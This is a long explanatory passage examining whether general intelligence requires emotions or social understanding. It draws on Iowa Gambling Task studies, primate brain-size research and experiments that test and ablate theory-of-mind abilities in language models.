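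Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, tried to establish whether the bodily signal or the knowledge came first. They measured players' skin conductance and, after every ten cards, asked them what they knew about the decks. The players did well, but their skin reactions before a draw didn't differ between good and bad decks at any stage, even after they could say which decks were which. Most players had some knowledge of the decks from about the 20th card, although it remained patchy. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes these findings and reports a further experiment, in which the chances of winning changed during the game. That experiment also failed to support Damasio's theory, though according to the paper a failed prediction shouldn't be treated as a refutation.

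These experiments remove one explanation of the patients' difficulty, but the difficulty remains and there are other explanations for it. The bad decks look better at first because deck A has no loss until the third card and deck B has none until the ninth. A patient who was slow to change his mind after a good start would keep drawing from them even if his feelings were normal. Deck B would also attract anyone who cared more about how often they lost than how much.

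If Damasio is right, the patients show that people need feelings to manage their lives well, even when they can still pass an intelligence test. This counts against their general intelligence only if general intelligence includes choosing well, not just working out the consequences of each choice. Injuries in adulthood also can't show whether a child could learn to reason without emotion. And the game is supposed to call on unease about a deck of cards, which doesn't involve understanding anybody.

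### Do machines need emotions or only scores?

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made a similar argument about machines. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he suggested that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions, rather than whether intelligent machines could have them. He later described emotions as different ways of thinking. A frightened person, for instance, stops weighing distant plans and concentrates on escape. On this view, emotion helps a mind choose which of its many methods to use.

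Yann LeCun, one of the developers of modern neural networks, gives emotion a more specific role in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His proposed machine has a world model and a cost module, which measures how bad a predicted outcome would be. One part of the cost module is built in and doesn't change. It might rate a low battery as bad, much as hunger is bad for an animal. The other part learns to predict those ratings. A robot on Mars could learn that dust storms lead to low batteries, and then rate a storm on the horizon as bad before its battery ran low. LeCun is willing to call such anticipations emotions.

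John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that robots should not have human-like emotions. He didn't expect them to appear automatically in an intelligent machine, so designers could leave them out.

McCarthy and LeCun disagree less than they appear to. McCarthy objected to emotions like ours, and a machine can treat a flat battery as something to avoid without being jealous, lonely or proud. The robot would seek shelter from the storm in any case, but whether that response is fear depends on whether fear has to feel like something.

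A simple scoring program can handle the Iowa Gambling Task without anything resembling a gut feeling. It could draw one card from each deck, then always choose the deck with the highest average result so far. At first it would choose A and B, as people do. But the $1,250 loss on the ninth card from B would bring that deck's average below zero, and A's average would be down to $10 after five cards. The averages for C and D never fall below $25, so the program would not return to A or B. It would take 14 of its 100 cards from those two bad decks and 86 from the good ones.

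The program has an advantage that Damasio's patients didn't have at home, because the game prints the score on every card. Somebody choosing between two jobs has to weigh a longer commute against more interesting work without being given a score for either. People may use their feelings to do this. A machine would need another source of scores, and supplying one is the difficulty Byrnes raised about the Judge. It is a hard problem, but the scores don't have to come from anything like human emotion. An engineer could program a robot on Mars to lose points for each kilogram of wasted steel and each hour without power.

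In Minsky's account, emotions change how the mind works, so a score alone is not enough. Simple rules can produce some of these changes too. A robot could drop every other task when its battery falls below 10 per cent and consider only routes to the charger. This would narrow its attention as fear does, and could serve the same purpose, without being much like fear in other respects.

Human emotions might be harder to replace in a machine that has to understand people. When a man sees a stranger gripping the rail of a high balcony, he may guess how she feels by remembering his own fear of heights. A machine without that fear would have to learn from what people do and say on balconies. It might learn this very well, or it might make mistakes in situations that few people have described. The Iowa Gambling Task has only one player, so its results can't show which would happen.

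## Evidence from animals: whether social life produced intelligence

Animal species differ in sociability far more than people do. Chimpanzees live in communities, adult orangutans spend most of their time alone, and octopuses have little contact with each other except to mate. If social life produced intelligence, more sociable species should generally be more intelligent. Biologists have been testing this prediction for about fifty years.

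### Robinson Crusoe and the termites

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey observed that apes reason impressively in laboratories but seem to have little to reason about in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they found food easily and did little except eat, sleep and play. Evolution doesn't usually preserve abilities that an animal never needs, so he asked what the apes' intelligence was for.

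Humphrey thought that finding food, the obvious use for intelligence, took knowledge more than reasoning. Chimpanzees catch termites by poking a probe into the mound. When the researcher Geza Teleki tried it, he could not work out beforehand which probe to use, where to put it or how to twiddle it. He had to learn by trial and error or, better, by copying Leakey, an experienced old chimpanzee.

Humphrey concluded that apes need their intelligence for dealing with each other, an idea known as the social intelligence hypothesis. Robinson Crusoe had to find food and shelter alone on his island, but in Humphrey's view his life became really difficult when Friday arrived, because a companion might change his plans in response to what Crusoe did. Humphrey compares social life to chess, in which a player has to consider several possible replies to every move. Animals that outwit their companions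 tend to leave more offspring, so each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last. Humphrey acknowledged that Alison Jolly had anticipated much of the hypothesis in a 1966 paper on lemurs.

He also thought that apes and people can acquire their practical knowledge only in a community, where the young can experiment safely and copy their elders. This claim is separate from the one about rivals and matters more for machines.

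Humphrey believed that people do science with essentially the same intelligence they evolved for dealing with each other, but he thought it could mislead them. For example, a gambler who keeps betting on red because he has already lost on red is treating the roulette wheel like a person who might eventually give in. If Humphrey is right, a machine that had never dealt with people might be less likely to make this mistake.

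### Group size, fruit and the size of the brain

Humphrey's hypothesis predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent, but he had no agreed way of measuring either. Wolves seemed less intelligent than their social life would predict, and orangutans seemed more so. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared two things he could measure in primates, the average size of a species' groups and its neocortex ratio, which is the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Primates that lived in larger groups had higher ratios, while the amount of fruit in their diet made no apparent difference. Dunbar proposed that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can manage, because an animal in a group has to feed itself, keep up with the others and defuse quarrels. He extended the trend to humans and arrived at a natural group size of about 150,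 which became known as Dunbar's number.

Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, call the relationship between group size and brain size in primates remarkably robust, because group size correlates with many different measures of the brain. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021) reports more mixed evidence. Several studies have repeated Dunbar's result, but others found no significant relationship. Most of them used the same brain data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each team had measured new brains.

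Alex DeCasien became suspicious of the hypothesis as a doctoral student. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, she recalls finding one study in which monogamous primates had the largest brains, and another in which the largest brains belonged to species that live and mate in groups of several males and females. Researchers had presented both results as support for the social explanation.

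*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used a much larger sample of primates and adjusted for body size and for how closely the species were related. The second adjustment is necessary because ten closely related monkey species with large brains and large groups may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. After these adjustments, fruit-eating species had larger brains than leaf-eating ones, and neither group size nor mating system explained the differences in brain size. A separate meta-analysis by Powell and colleagues, described in *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025), also linked brain size to diet and the size of an animal's home range but not to group size.

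DeCasien suggests two reasons why fruit might matter. It grows in scattered places, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may take more thought than eating leaves. It also provides more energy, and large brains use a lot of energy. If the second reason is the main one, fruit only supplied the energy for large brains, and primates might still have needed those brains for social life. According to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), DeCasien thinks that foraging, social structure and intelligence probably evolved together, but that diet mattered more for brain size.

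Dunbar and Shultz reply that many critics have misunderstood the hypothesis. In their version, primates form groups to solve a problem in their surroundings and need large brains to hold those groups together. Diet and social life would then both be part of the explanation. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because a link between brain size and the animals' surroundings no longer counts clearly against it.

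### What the animals could do

Brain size is only an indirect sign of intelligence, so some researchers have tested animals directly. The largest of these studies, *The evolution of self control* (2014), by Evan MacLean and colleagues, gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then had to look in another after watching the experimenter move it there. In the second, it learned to reach food through the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of grabbing at the food it could see. Species with larger brains did better on the two tasks. Primates with more varied diets also tended to do better, but group size didn't strongly predict performance.

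The two tasks may not measure the same ability, though. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed the results for 14 primate species. They found that success with the moved food correlated with group size and how far the group travels each day, while success with the transparent tube correlated mainly with the amount of fruit in the diet. They argue that the first task tests the kind of self-control that keeps a group together, as when a hungry baboon stops eating because the others are leaving, and that the second tests an understanding of physical causes.

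Their analysis covers few species, and they didn't correct for family relationships because earlier studies had found that these made no difference. They also count the distance animals travel each day as a social measurement, although it arguably has as much to do with food. They prefer the explanation that self-control allows animals to live in larger groups. If so, the correlation would show that social life requires self-control, not that social life produced intelligence.

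Group living might also make animals better at social tasks without making them more intelligent in general. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task, but group size didn't predict success on a nonsocial task.

A study of carnivores found a similar result across more species. In *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores*, Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) tested 140 zoo animals from 39 species, including bears, wolves, otters and cheetahs. Each animal was given a steel mesh box with food inside, scaled to its body size, which it could open with a lever (University of Michigan, *Brain power in animals*). Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often. Species that live in larger groups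 did not, according to Kay Holekamp, the senior author, who had expected them to if the social hypothesis could predict success at non-social problems. One box is a narrow test, and it favors animals with dexterous paws. But it does test whether intelligence produced by social life carries over to other problems, as Humphrey's hypothesis requires.

Solitary animals fit the hypothesis least well. Dunbar and Shultz mention that cuttlefish do well on two tests in which an animal has to resist the more tempting option, either by waiting for a better reward or by choosing a smaller one. Cuttlefish and their relatives, the octopuses, live mostly alone, and their parents don't raise them, so the young have nobody to copy. Octopuses are still well known for getting into closed jars. Neither animal is generally intelligent in the way people are, so their abilities don't refute the claim that *general*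 intelligence requires social understanding, but they do show that an animal can become quite good at solving problems with almost no social life.

### Learning from other people

The cultural intelligence hypothesis is about humans, so most of these results don't bear on it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues argue that people are born much better than other apes at learning from each other, not at everything, and that they get most of their other abilities through this learning. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have similarly argued that humans need social learning to adapt to new surroundings. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the abilities that distinguish people from other apes.

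Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the hypothesis on 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose this age because the children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should do better at everything. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should be ahead only on the social tasks. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, and the percentages of correct responses included these:

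| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, and were much worse at using the stick. But they did about twice as well on the social tasks, and were far better at learning from a demonstration. Guessing could sometimes succeed on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which probably made the species look more alike on the physical tasks than they are. But guessing can't explain why the chimpanzees did better on some of the physical tasks.

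A human ran all the tests, and an ape might learn more from another ape. Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that having a human tester mattered. The apes had also grown up with human carers and were bolder than the children with new people and objects.

The study shows that children are ahead socially before they are ahead in most other ways. We would expect this if children use their social skills to learn everything else, but Herrmann and colleagues didn't follow the children to find out whether they did. Social skill alone is also not enough for general intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have not used their understanding of people to learn skills such as arithmetic.

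Herrmann and colleagues also suggest another explanation for their results, that people may have a special ability to think about causes they can't see, such as another person's wishes. This would explain why the children did better than the apes on the three physical tasks that required judging a cause before touching anything, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. The explanation fits Hawkins's view of people as just part of the world. If it is right, a robot that could infer a cracked gear from the sound of a drill would have much of what it needed to infer a wish from a glance, even if it had never met anyone. But Herrmann and colleagues think it plausible that the ability evolved first for understanding people and humans only later applied it to objects.

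Moll and Tomasello (2007) make the stronger claim that children who regularly take part in cooperative activities develop new and more powerful ways of representing things. If so, culture provides part of the ability to think as well as the contents of thought, and an adult couldn't simply discard what she learned from dealing with people and keep the rest.

### A social path to artificial intelligence

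Some AI researchers think that machines will have to follow a similar path. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) start from the problem of where a learner gets new data. They argue that a system trained on a fixed collection of data, however large, can't go beyond the relationships in it. They say, for example, that a system trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, the pattern of stripes that light makes after passing through two narrow openings.

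A machine that produces its own data by acting and seeing what happens soon stops seeing anything new in a small, unchanging world, because it finds something that works and keeps doing it. Other agents prevent this by changing the world. When cheetahs become faster, gazelles have to become faster too, which puts pressure on the cheetahs again. Something similar happens when a program learns a game by playing against itself. Its opponent is always about as strong as it is, whereas a beginner that played only grandmasters would lose every game and never find out which of its moves were good.

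Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope that such interactions can produce "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates the conditions for the next. Human culture does this because language and teaching preserve one generation's discoveries for the next to improve. The researchers admit that AI systems with many agents had not yet done so. In games with two players and one winner, the range of useful strategies shrinks as the players improve, so they eventually stop surprising each other. Imitation is limited because a learner can copy only what somebody already does. The paper proposes combining rivalry, cooperation, imitation and culture in one system, since each has had only partial success alone.

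Even if the proposal works, the other agents don't have to be human. A program that plays Go against copies of itself faces an opponent with no feelings, and can become superb at the game without learning that people have feelings. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also mention *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, so a program has to deal with what people want. But that is a requirement of the game, and doesn't show that a program has to play *Diplomacy* before it can learn engineering.

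The double-slit experiment is an odd example for a social theory of discovery, because the new data came from light. Thomas Young needed a light source and two openings, which a robot on Mars could also set up. Defenders of the theory could reply that Young had a reason to try the experiment only because people had argued for more than a century about what light was. That is a fair point about Young, but a machine might find its own reason, for instance by noticing that its theory of light made two conflicting predictions.

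### From evolution to machines

According to DeepMind's summary of *No agent is an island* (2023), the findings about natural intelligence "suggest constraints on the space of workable algorithms". This is a reasonable suggestion about where to look, but it doesn't show that machines *must* be social, because the way an ability arose doesn't determine what it requires. Humphrey speculates that farming began when people treated plants as partners who would return a favour. He may be right, but harvesting wheat with a combine harvester doesn't depend on that belief.

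Evolution also had limits that engineers don't. Each increase in brain size had to help animals get the extra food it required and leave surviving offspring, and apes may have needed clever rivals for more intelligence to be that useful. An engineer can decide to pay for a larger system. And if DeCasien is right about fruit, social life may not have been the main route to intelligence even among primates.

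The inference from evolution to machines could still hold with two further premises. The first is that no learner can get enough knowledge to be generally intelligent without learning from others. The second is that learning from others requires understanding what they are trying to do. If both were true, any learner would need social understanding to become generally intelligent, regardless of how human intelligence evolved.

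The first premise can't be true of each piece of knowledge separately, because somebody had to discover it without a teacher. It is more plausible for a large body of knowledge. Suppose an engineer's training contains 2,000 discoveries, and each would take a year to make alone. Nobody would live long enough to make them all. A thousand robots could finish in two years by dividing up the work and copying each other's records, and a robot can copy a record of which alloy cracked without considering what another robot wants. But this works only if they can make the discoveries in any order. If each discovery depended on the one before, a thousand robots would take as long as one, and they would have a strong reason to start from what people already know. Engineers can test how far a machine can get from its own experience.

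The second premise is doubtful for simple lessons. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention programs that learn to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze, which they could do without any idea why it turns left. But copying can fail when circumstances change. If the leader took a detour to avoid a puddle, a follower that copied only the route will keep taking the detour after the puddle has dried, while one that understood the reason will go straight across. Engineers also learn many practices whose original reasons no longer apply, such as safety margins for materials that nobody uses any more. A machine could sometimes work out the reason for a practice by studying the physical world. But if the reason was something that a person wanted, as with a window in the crew's quarters, there may be no physical clue, and the machine would have to learn about the person. Studying language models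 could help show how much of this understanding a learner picks up from people's writing, and whether its other abilities depend on it.

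## Experiments on language models

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and much of that text describes what somebody wanted, feared or wrongly believed. The models can also do mathematics and write programs. Researchers can therefore measure how well a model understands people, damage the parts that seem responsible for that understanding, and test which other abilities the model loses.

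### Tests of emotion and belief

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for each test, and the researchers tested the new and original versions on 467 people. AI companies have since released stronger models.

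These scores are relevant to whether a machine without human emotions, such as a fear of heights, could still understand them in people. Learning from text seems to be enough to answer the kind of questions psychologists use in tests, whether or not the models feel anything.

Tests of belief have a longer and more contentious history. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's models did very well on false-belief stories like the Sally-Anne test. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam tells a friend she has found. Tomer Ullman objected that models often fail when such a story is changed slightly. If the bag is transparent, for instance, Sam can see the popcorn, but a model that has only learned the usual answer will still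 say "chocolate". In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people and found further signs that the models could follow beliefs and intentions. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind.

### Do the tests measure understanding?

*ToMBench* (2024) relates a worry like Ullman's to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for a sign to stop tapping. A model might similarly rely on some feature of the wording that happens to accompany the right answer. Sally-Anne stories are common in psychology textbooks, so a model's training data probably includes many of them, along with the answers.

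*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) examines how models answer theory-of-mind questions. The researchers trained models on these questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. Models with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) became more accurate and wrote out clear reasoning about who believed what. Models with three billion or fewer also became accurate, but their written reasoning became shorter and lost most of its meaning. The paper suggests that a model may pass these tests without simulating anyone's mental state. That doesn't quite follow, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, just as a child who correctly says that Sally will look in the basket may have thought about what Sally believes without being able to explain it.

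The form of a question can also affect the score. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Kosinski's stories to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model. The basic version scored 67 per cent, and a version with extra training in following instructions scored 38 per cent. The extra training probably changed how the model responds when asked to finish a sentence, rather than removing that much knowledge of people.

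Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a different criticism, that most of these tests measure only whether a model can predict what others will do, which they call literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt sensibly to a particular partner's behavior. Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock. Predicting another rock shows literal theory of mind, but the model shows functional theory of mind only if it then plays paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models, which anyone can download, predicted well but had trouble adapting even to very simple partners.

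One reply is that such a model understands its partner but chooses its own actions badly. Predicting behaviour is part of social understanding, so these models would have some of it. But the criticism still matters for whether a model can do a job that involves people, because the job also requires acting on predictions, as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian she expects to step out.

Researchers have also begun to build tests that require a model to act. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites one for embodied agents and another based on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player has to work out why a partner gave one hint and not another, then play a card accordingly.

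### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is a more practical test because the model has to affect a real person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further AI moved them.

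| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

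Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead over the coached debaters to the amount of information it could present, an explanation that doesn't require the models to be very good at reading people. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers made the AI keep to about 50 words and wait as long as a debater would have taken, its lead disappeared.

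A leaflet can also change someone's mind without understanding them. Still, the AI at human speed did as well as some of the best debaters in the world. It may have chosen facts to suit each person, or it may have used facts that persuade nearly everybody. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, so the persuasion results are stronger evidence of how well models can influence people than of how well they understand them.

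### Do social and general ability rise together?

If general intelligence depends on social understanding, models bad at one should be bad at the other. A comparison of old and new models fits this. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) assembled 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Six much larger models averaged 85 per cent on formal reasoning, 81 on physical reasoning and 83 on social reasoning, where guessing would score 25.

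Model size probably explains much of the correlation between social and mathematical scores. Among the basic Llama models that Wu and colleagues tested on false-belief stories, the two smaller ones scored about 51 per cent, while the two with eight billion parameters scored about 61 per cent. Larger models also tend to be better at mathematics, so the two scores would rise together even if neither ability contributed to the other. Developers also try to improve all of a model's abilities at once, which makes it even harder to tell whether one contributes to another.

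Comparing models of the same size is fairer. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) gave the same additional training to OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2, each with about a billion parameters. OLMo did clearly better on school mathematics problems, scoring 44 per cent to Llama's 36. Llama did slightly better on ToMi, a set of theory-of-mind questions, scoring 56 per cent to OLMo's 52, but ToMi has only 618 questions, so this gap could easily be chance. Still, OLMo's advantage in mathematics didn't come with any visible advantage in understanding people.

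To find out whether a model uses its social understanding when it does mathematics, researchers have to disable that understanding rather than rely on comparisons like these.

### A model with a removable social module

AlKhamissi and colleagues built a language model whose social part they could remove. They made four copies of each layer of an existing model to serve as modules for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They trained the modules on 3,055 worked answers, in which GPT-4o had assigned each phrase to one of the four modules. The questions covered mathematics and logic, general knowledge, and social matters such as irony, deceit and what a character in a story believes. The researchers then trained a router, which decides which module handles each word or part of a word. Finally, they trained the whole system on 939,000 further examples. The modules largely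 kept their roles during this last stage, although the training didn't require it.

The researchers then removed one module at a time. Without the logic module, scores fell sharply on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics word problems, and on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Without the social module, scores on both rose slightly. A related comparison, in which the researchers removed whichever module they considered least relevant to a test, gives an idea of the size of the gain. The Llama version's score on GSM8K rose from 34.7 to 39.0 per cent and the OLMo version's from 45.5 to 47.6. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the project's page for the final version of the work, gives the social module as an example of the least relevant module for mathematics. It also reports the same pattern in a model with three billion parameters.

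This result is weaker evidence than it looks that a machine can do mathematics without social understanding, or even that social understanding gets in the way. All four modules began as copies of a model already trained on a great deal of text about people, and removing the social module doesn't remove what the logic module retains from that training.

The module also may not have been purely social. The researchers tried to locate it with a method from brain research, by looking for the units that respond most to stories about beliefs. The same method found the language and logic modules but not the social one, perhaps because the researchers used only ten pairs of stories. They also had GPT-4o sort the parts of a mixed reasoning test by module, and the "social" group included sports and film recommendations. Scores on that group also fell substantially without the world module.

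Even the complete models answered only about 5 per cent of the MATH questions correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep a little mathematical ability without its social module. It doesn't show that a model can keep general intelligence without it, because these models didn't have general intelligence to begin with.

Removing the language module had a much larger effect. Scores on nearly every test fell substantially, usually to the level of guessing, although MATH scores fell less because the questions are mostly symbols. Someone who thinks intelligence requires social understanding could argue that the language module contained the important part of that understanding. To answer a word problem, a model has to work out what the questioner wants to know, and it may do that while processing the language. On this view, the social module handled only overtly social matters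 such as irony and grief. The argument is hard to rule out, but it applies only to understanding questions, and a robot that detects a jammed drill with its own sensors has no questioner to understand.

### Disabling the neurons behind social reasoning

Han and colleagues studied six ordinary language models that were not divided into modules and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The nine social tasks consisted of questions, usually a sentence or two long, about emotions, goals, beliefs, relationships and the right way to behave. For example, if Ali goes to the gym every day, what does Ali want?

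Each question came in two versions with different right answers. In one pair, Ali has either just won a competition and feels joyful or just lost it and feels sad. The researchers looked for neurons, small units inside the model, whose activity differed between the two versions and affected the answer. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity by how strongly the answer depended on that activity. They kept the top 0.1 per cent for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model.

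They then gave the model a different task and disabled the neurons they had found by replacing each neuron's activity with what it would have been in the other version of the question. If Ali had won, the selected neurons behaved as if Ali had lost, while the rest of the model worked normally. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons disabled | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
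|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disabling the social neurons did little harm to performance on the other tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that language models, much like the human brain, use largely separate neurons for each kind of reasoning. They suggest that this separation prevents different calculations from interfering with each other.

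The result for social reasoning is the least certain of the four. The difference between 7.9 and 2.0 narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. The difference may be small because the social tasks have less in common than the formal ones do, nine of which are simple arithmetic in digits or in words. For example, knowing that a winner feels joyful doesn't help much in judging whether someone may open a sibling's post. Psychologists have found that people's scores on different tests of social understanding also often agree poorly.

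A loss of 7.9 points also leaves most of the models' social ability intact. Simply switching the neurons off in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, lowered its scores by only 1.5 points on other social tasks and 0.6 on the rest. The experiment therefore shows that slightly impairing social reasoning impairs other abilities even less, but it doesn't show how a model with no social understanding would do at mathematics.

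Disabling more neurons had a greater effect on other kinds of task. When Han and colleagues disabled the top 5 per cent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, it lost 43 points on tasks of the same kind and about 17 on tasks of other kinds. These figures are averages over all four kinds of task, so they don't show the effect of disabling the social neurons in particular. But they suggest that removing all of a model's social reasoning might be impossible without also removing a good deal of its other abilities, perhaps because many of the additional neurons serve general purposes.

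### Damage that spread to other abilities

Wu and colleagues tried to find the parameters that theory of mind depends on most. They selected the ones that a model's answers to false-belief stories were most sensitive to. Changing all of these damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so they left alone any that were also important for that. They replaced the rest of the selected parameters with an average value, changing at most 5 in every 100,000 of the model's parameters.

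Changing these parameters was enough to lower the scores of most models. Across all of Kosinski's stories, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 62 to 49 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 67 to 43 per cent. Changing the same number of parameters at random had almost no effect. The falls are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most.

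The damaged models were also worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most did worse on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. Business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies were among the subjects where scores fell most. Scores on high-school mathematics and factual questions about the world fell less, and in some models improved.

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way the model represents the position of each word in a text. This isn't a social ability, so the damage doesn't necessarily show that other abilities depend on social understanding. Many language models represent position with rotary position embedding, which rotates the numbers representing a word by an angle that depends on its position. The parameters that Wu and colleagues changed are concentrated where this method has the most effect. Changing them also disturbed the model's attention,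 the process that determines which earlier words matter for predicting the next one.

The damage therefore seems to make a model worse at keeping track of its position in a text. This would cause errors on the Sally-Anne test, because the answer depends on whether Sally left before or after Anne moved the marble. It would also cause errors in copying out a paragraph, which requires no insight into anyone's mind.

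The control stories support this explanation. In one, James leaves his keys in a drawer and goes for a run, his wife sees them there, and nobody moves them. To say where James will look, a model only has to remember where the keys are. Qwen2.5-7B's score on stories of this kind fell from 62.5 per cent to 42.5 per cent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse at most of the controls but improved from 87.5 per cent to 96 per cent on stories about false beliefs about the contents of a container. A model that had lost only its theory of mind should have got worse at the false-belief stories and not at the controls.

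One model, Jamba-1.5-Mini, doesn't use rotary position embedding. Its theory-of-mind score rose slightly after the same treatment, from 62 per cent to 63. Wu and colleagues tried several amounts of damage, and none lowered the score. Theory of mind may therefore depend on different mechanisms in different models, so a clear result from one design might not hold for another.

### What the models had already learned

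All these experiments damaged models after training. At most, they could show that a trained model can do certain tasks without its social understanding, not that it could have learned those tasks without that understanding. Studies of adults with brain injuries have the same limitation.

The problem is worse for language models than it may seem, because they learn even mathematics from what people write. A textbook author chooses an example to make a point, leaves out a step that readers can fill in, and warns against a mistake that students often make. A model that could tell what the author was trying to do might learn more from the page than one that couldn't. After learning the method, the model could use it without thinking about the author. If researchers then removed its social understanding, the model would still solve equations with that method, and they couldn't tell how much that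 understanding had helped it learn.

Han and colleagues explain the separate neurons by arguing that if the same neurons handled several kinds of reasoning, training that improved one kind would tend to damage another. If they are right, learning about people might do nothing for a model's mathematics, or even hinder it. But separate neurons in a finished model don't show that the two kinds of learning were independent. A child might learn to count by playing shops with her grandmother, and years later do arithmetic without any activity in the brain regions she uses to think about her grandmother.

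The experiments cover only a narrow range of tasks. Hardly anyone who thinks general intelligence requires social understanding would say that a machine needs it to divide 666 by 18. They are more likely to mention bargaining, teaching, or planning a building for people to live in. A model without social understanding would presumably do badly on tasks like these, but people would still disagree about whether a general intelligence has to be able to do them.

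A better test of the learning claim would train a machine from the start on data that contains no information about people, which rules out all human writing. Removing only novels and letters would not be enough, since an engineering manual also has an author and intended readers.

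## Building capable machines that do not learn about people

A few machines have already learned difficult things without reading any human writing. None is generally intelligent, but they give some idea of how much a machine can learn without people, and several research groups are trying to take the approach much further.

### AlphaZero

In 2017 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human. Earlier programs had relied on records of human games or on advice from strong players. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, as Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) recounts.

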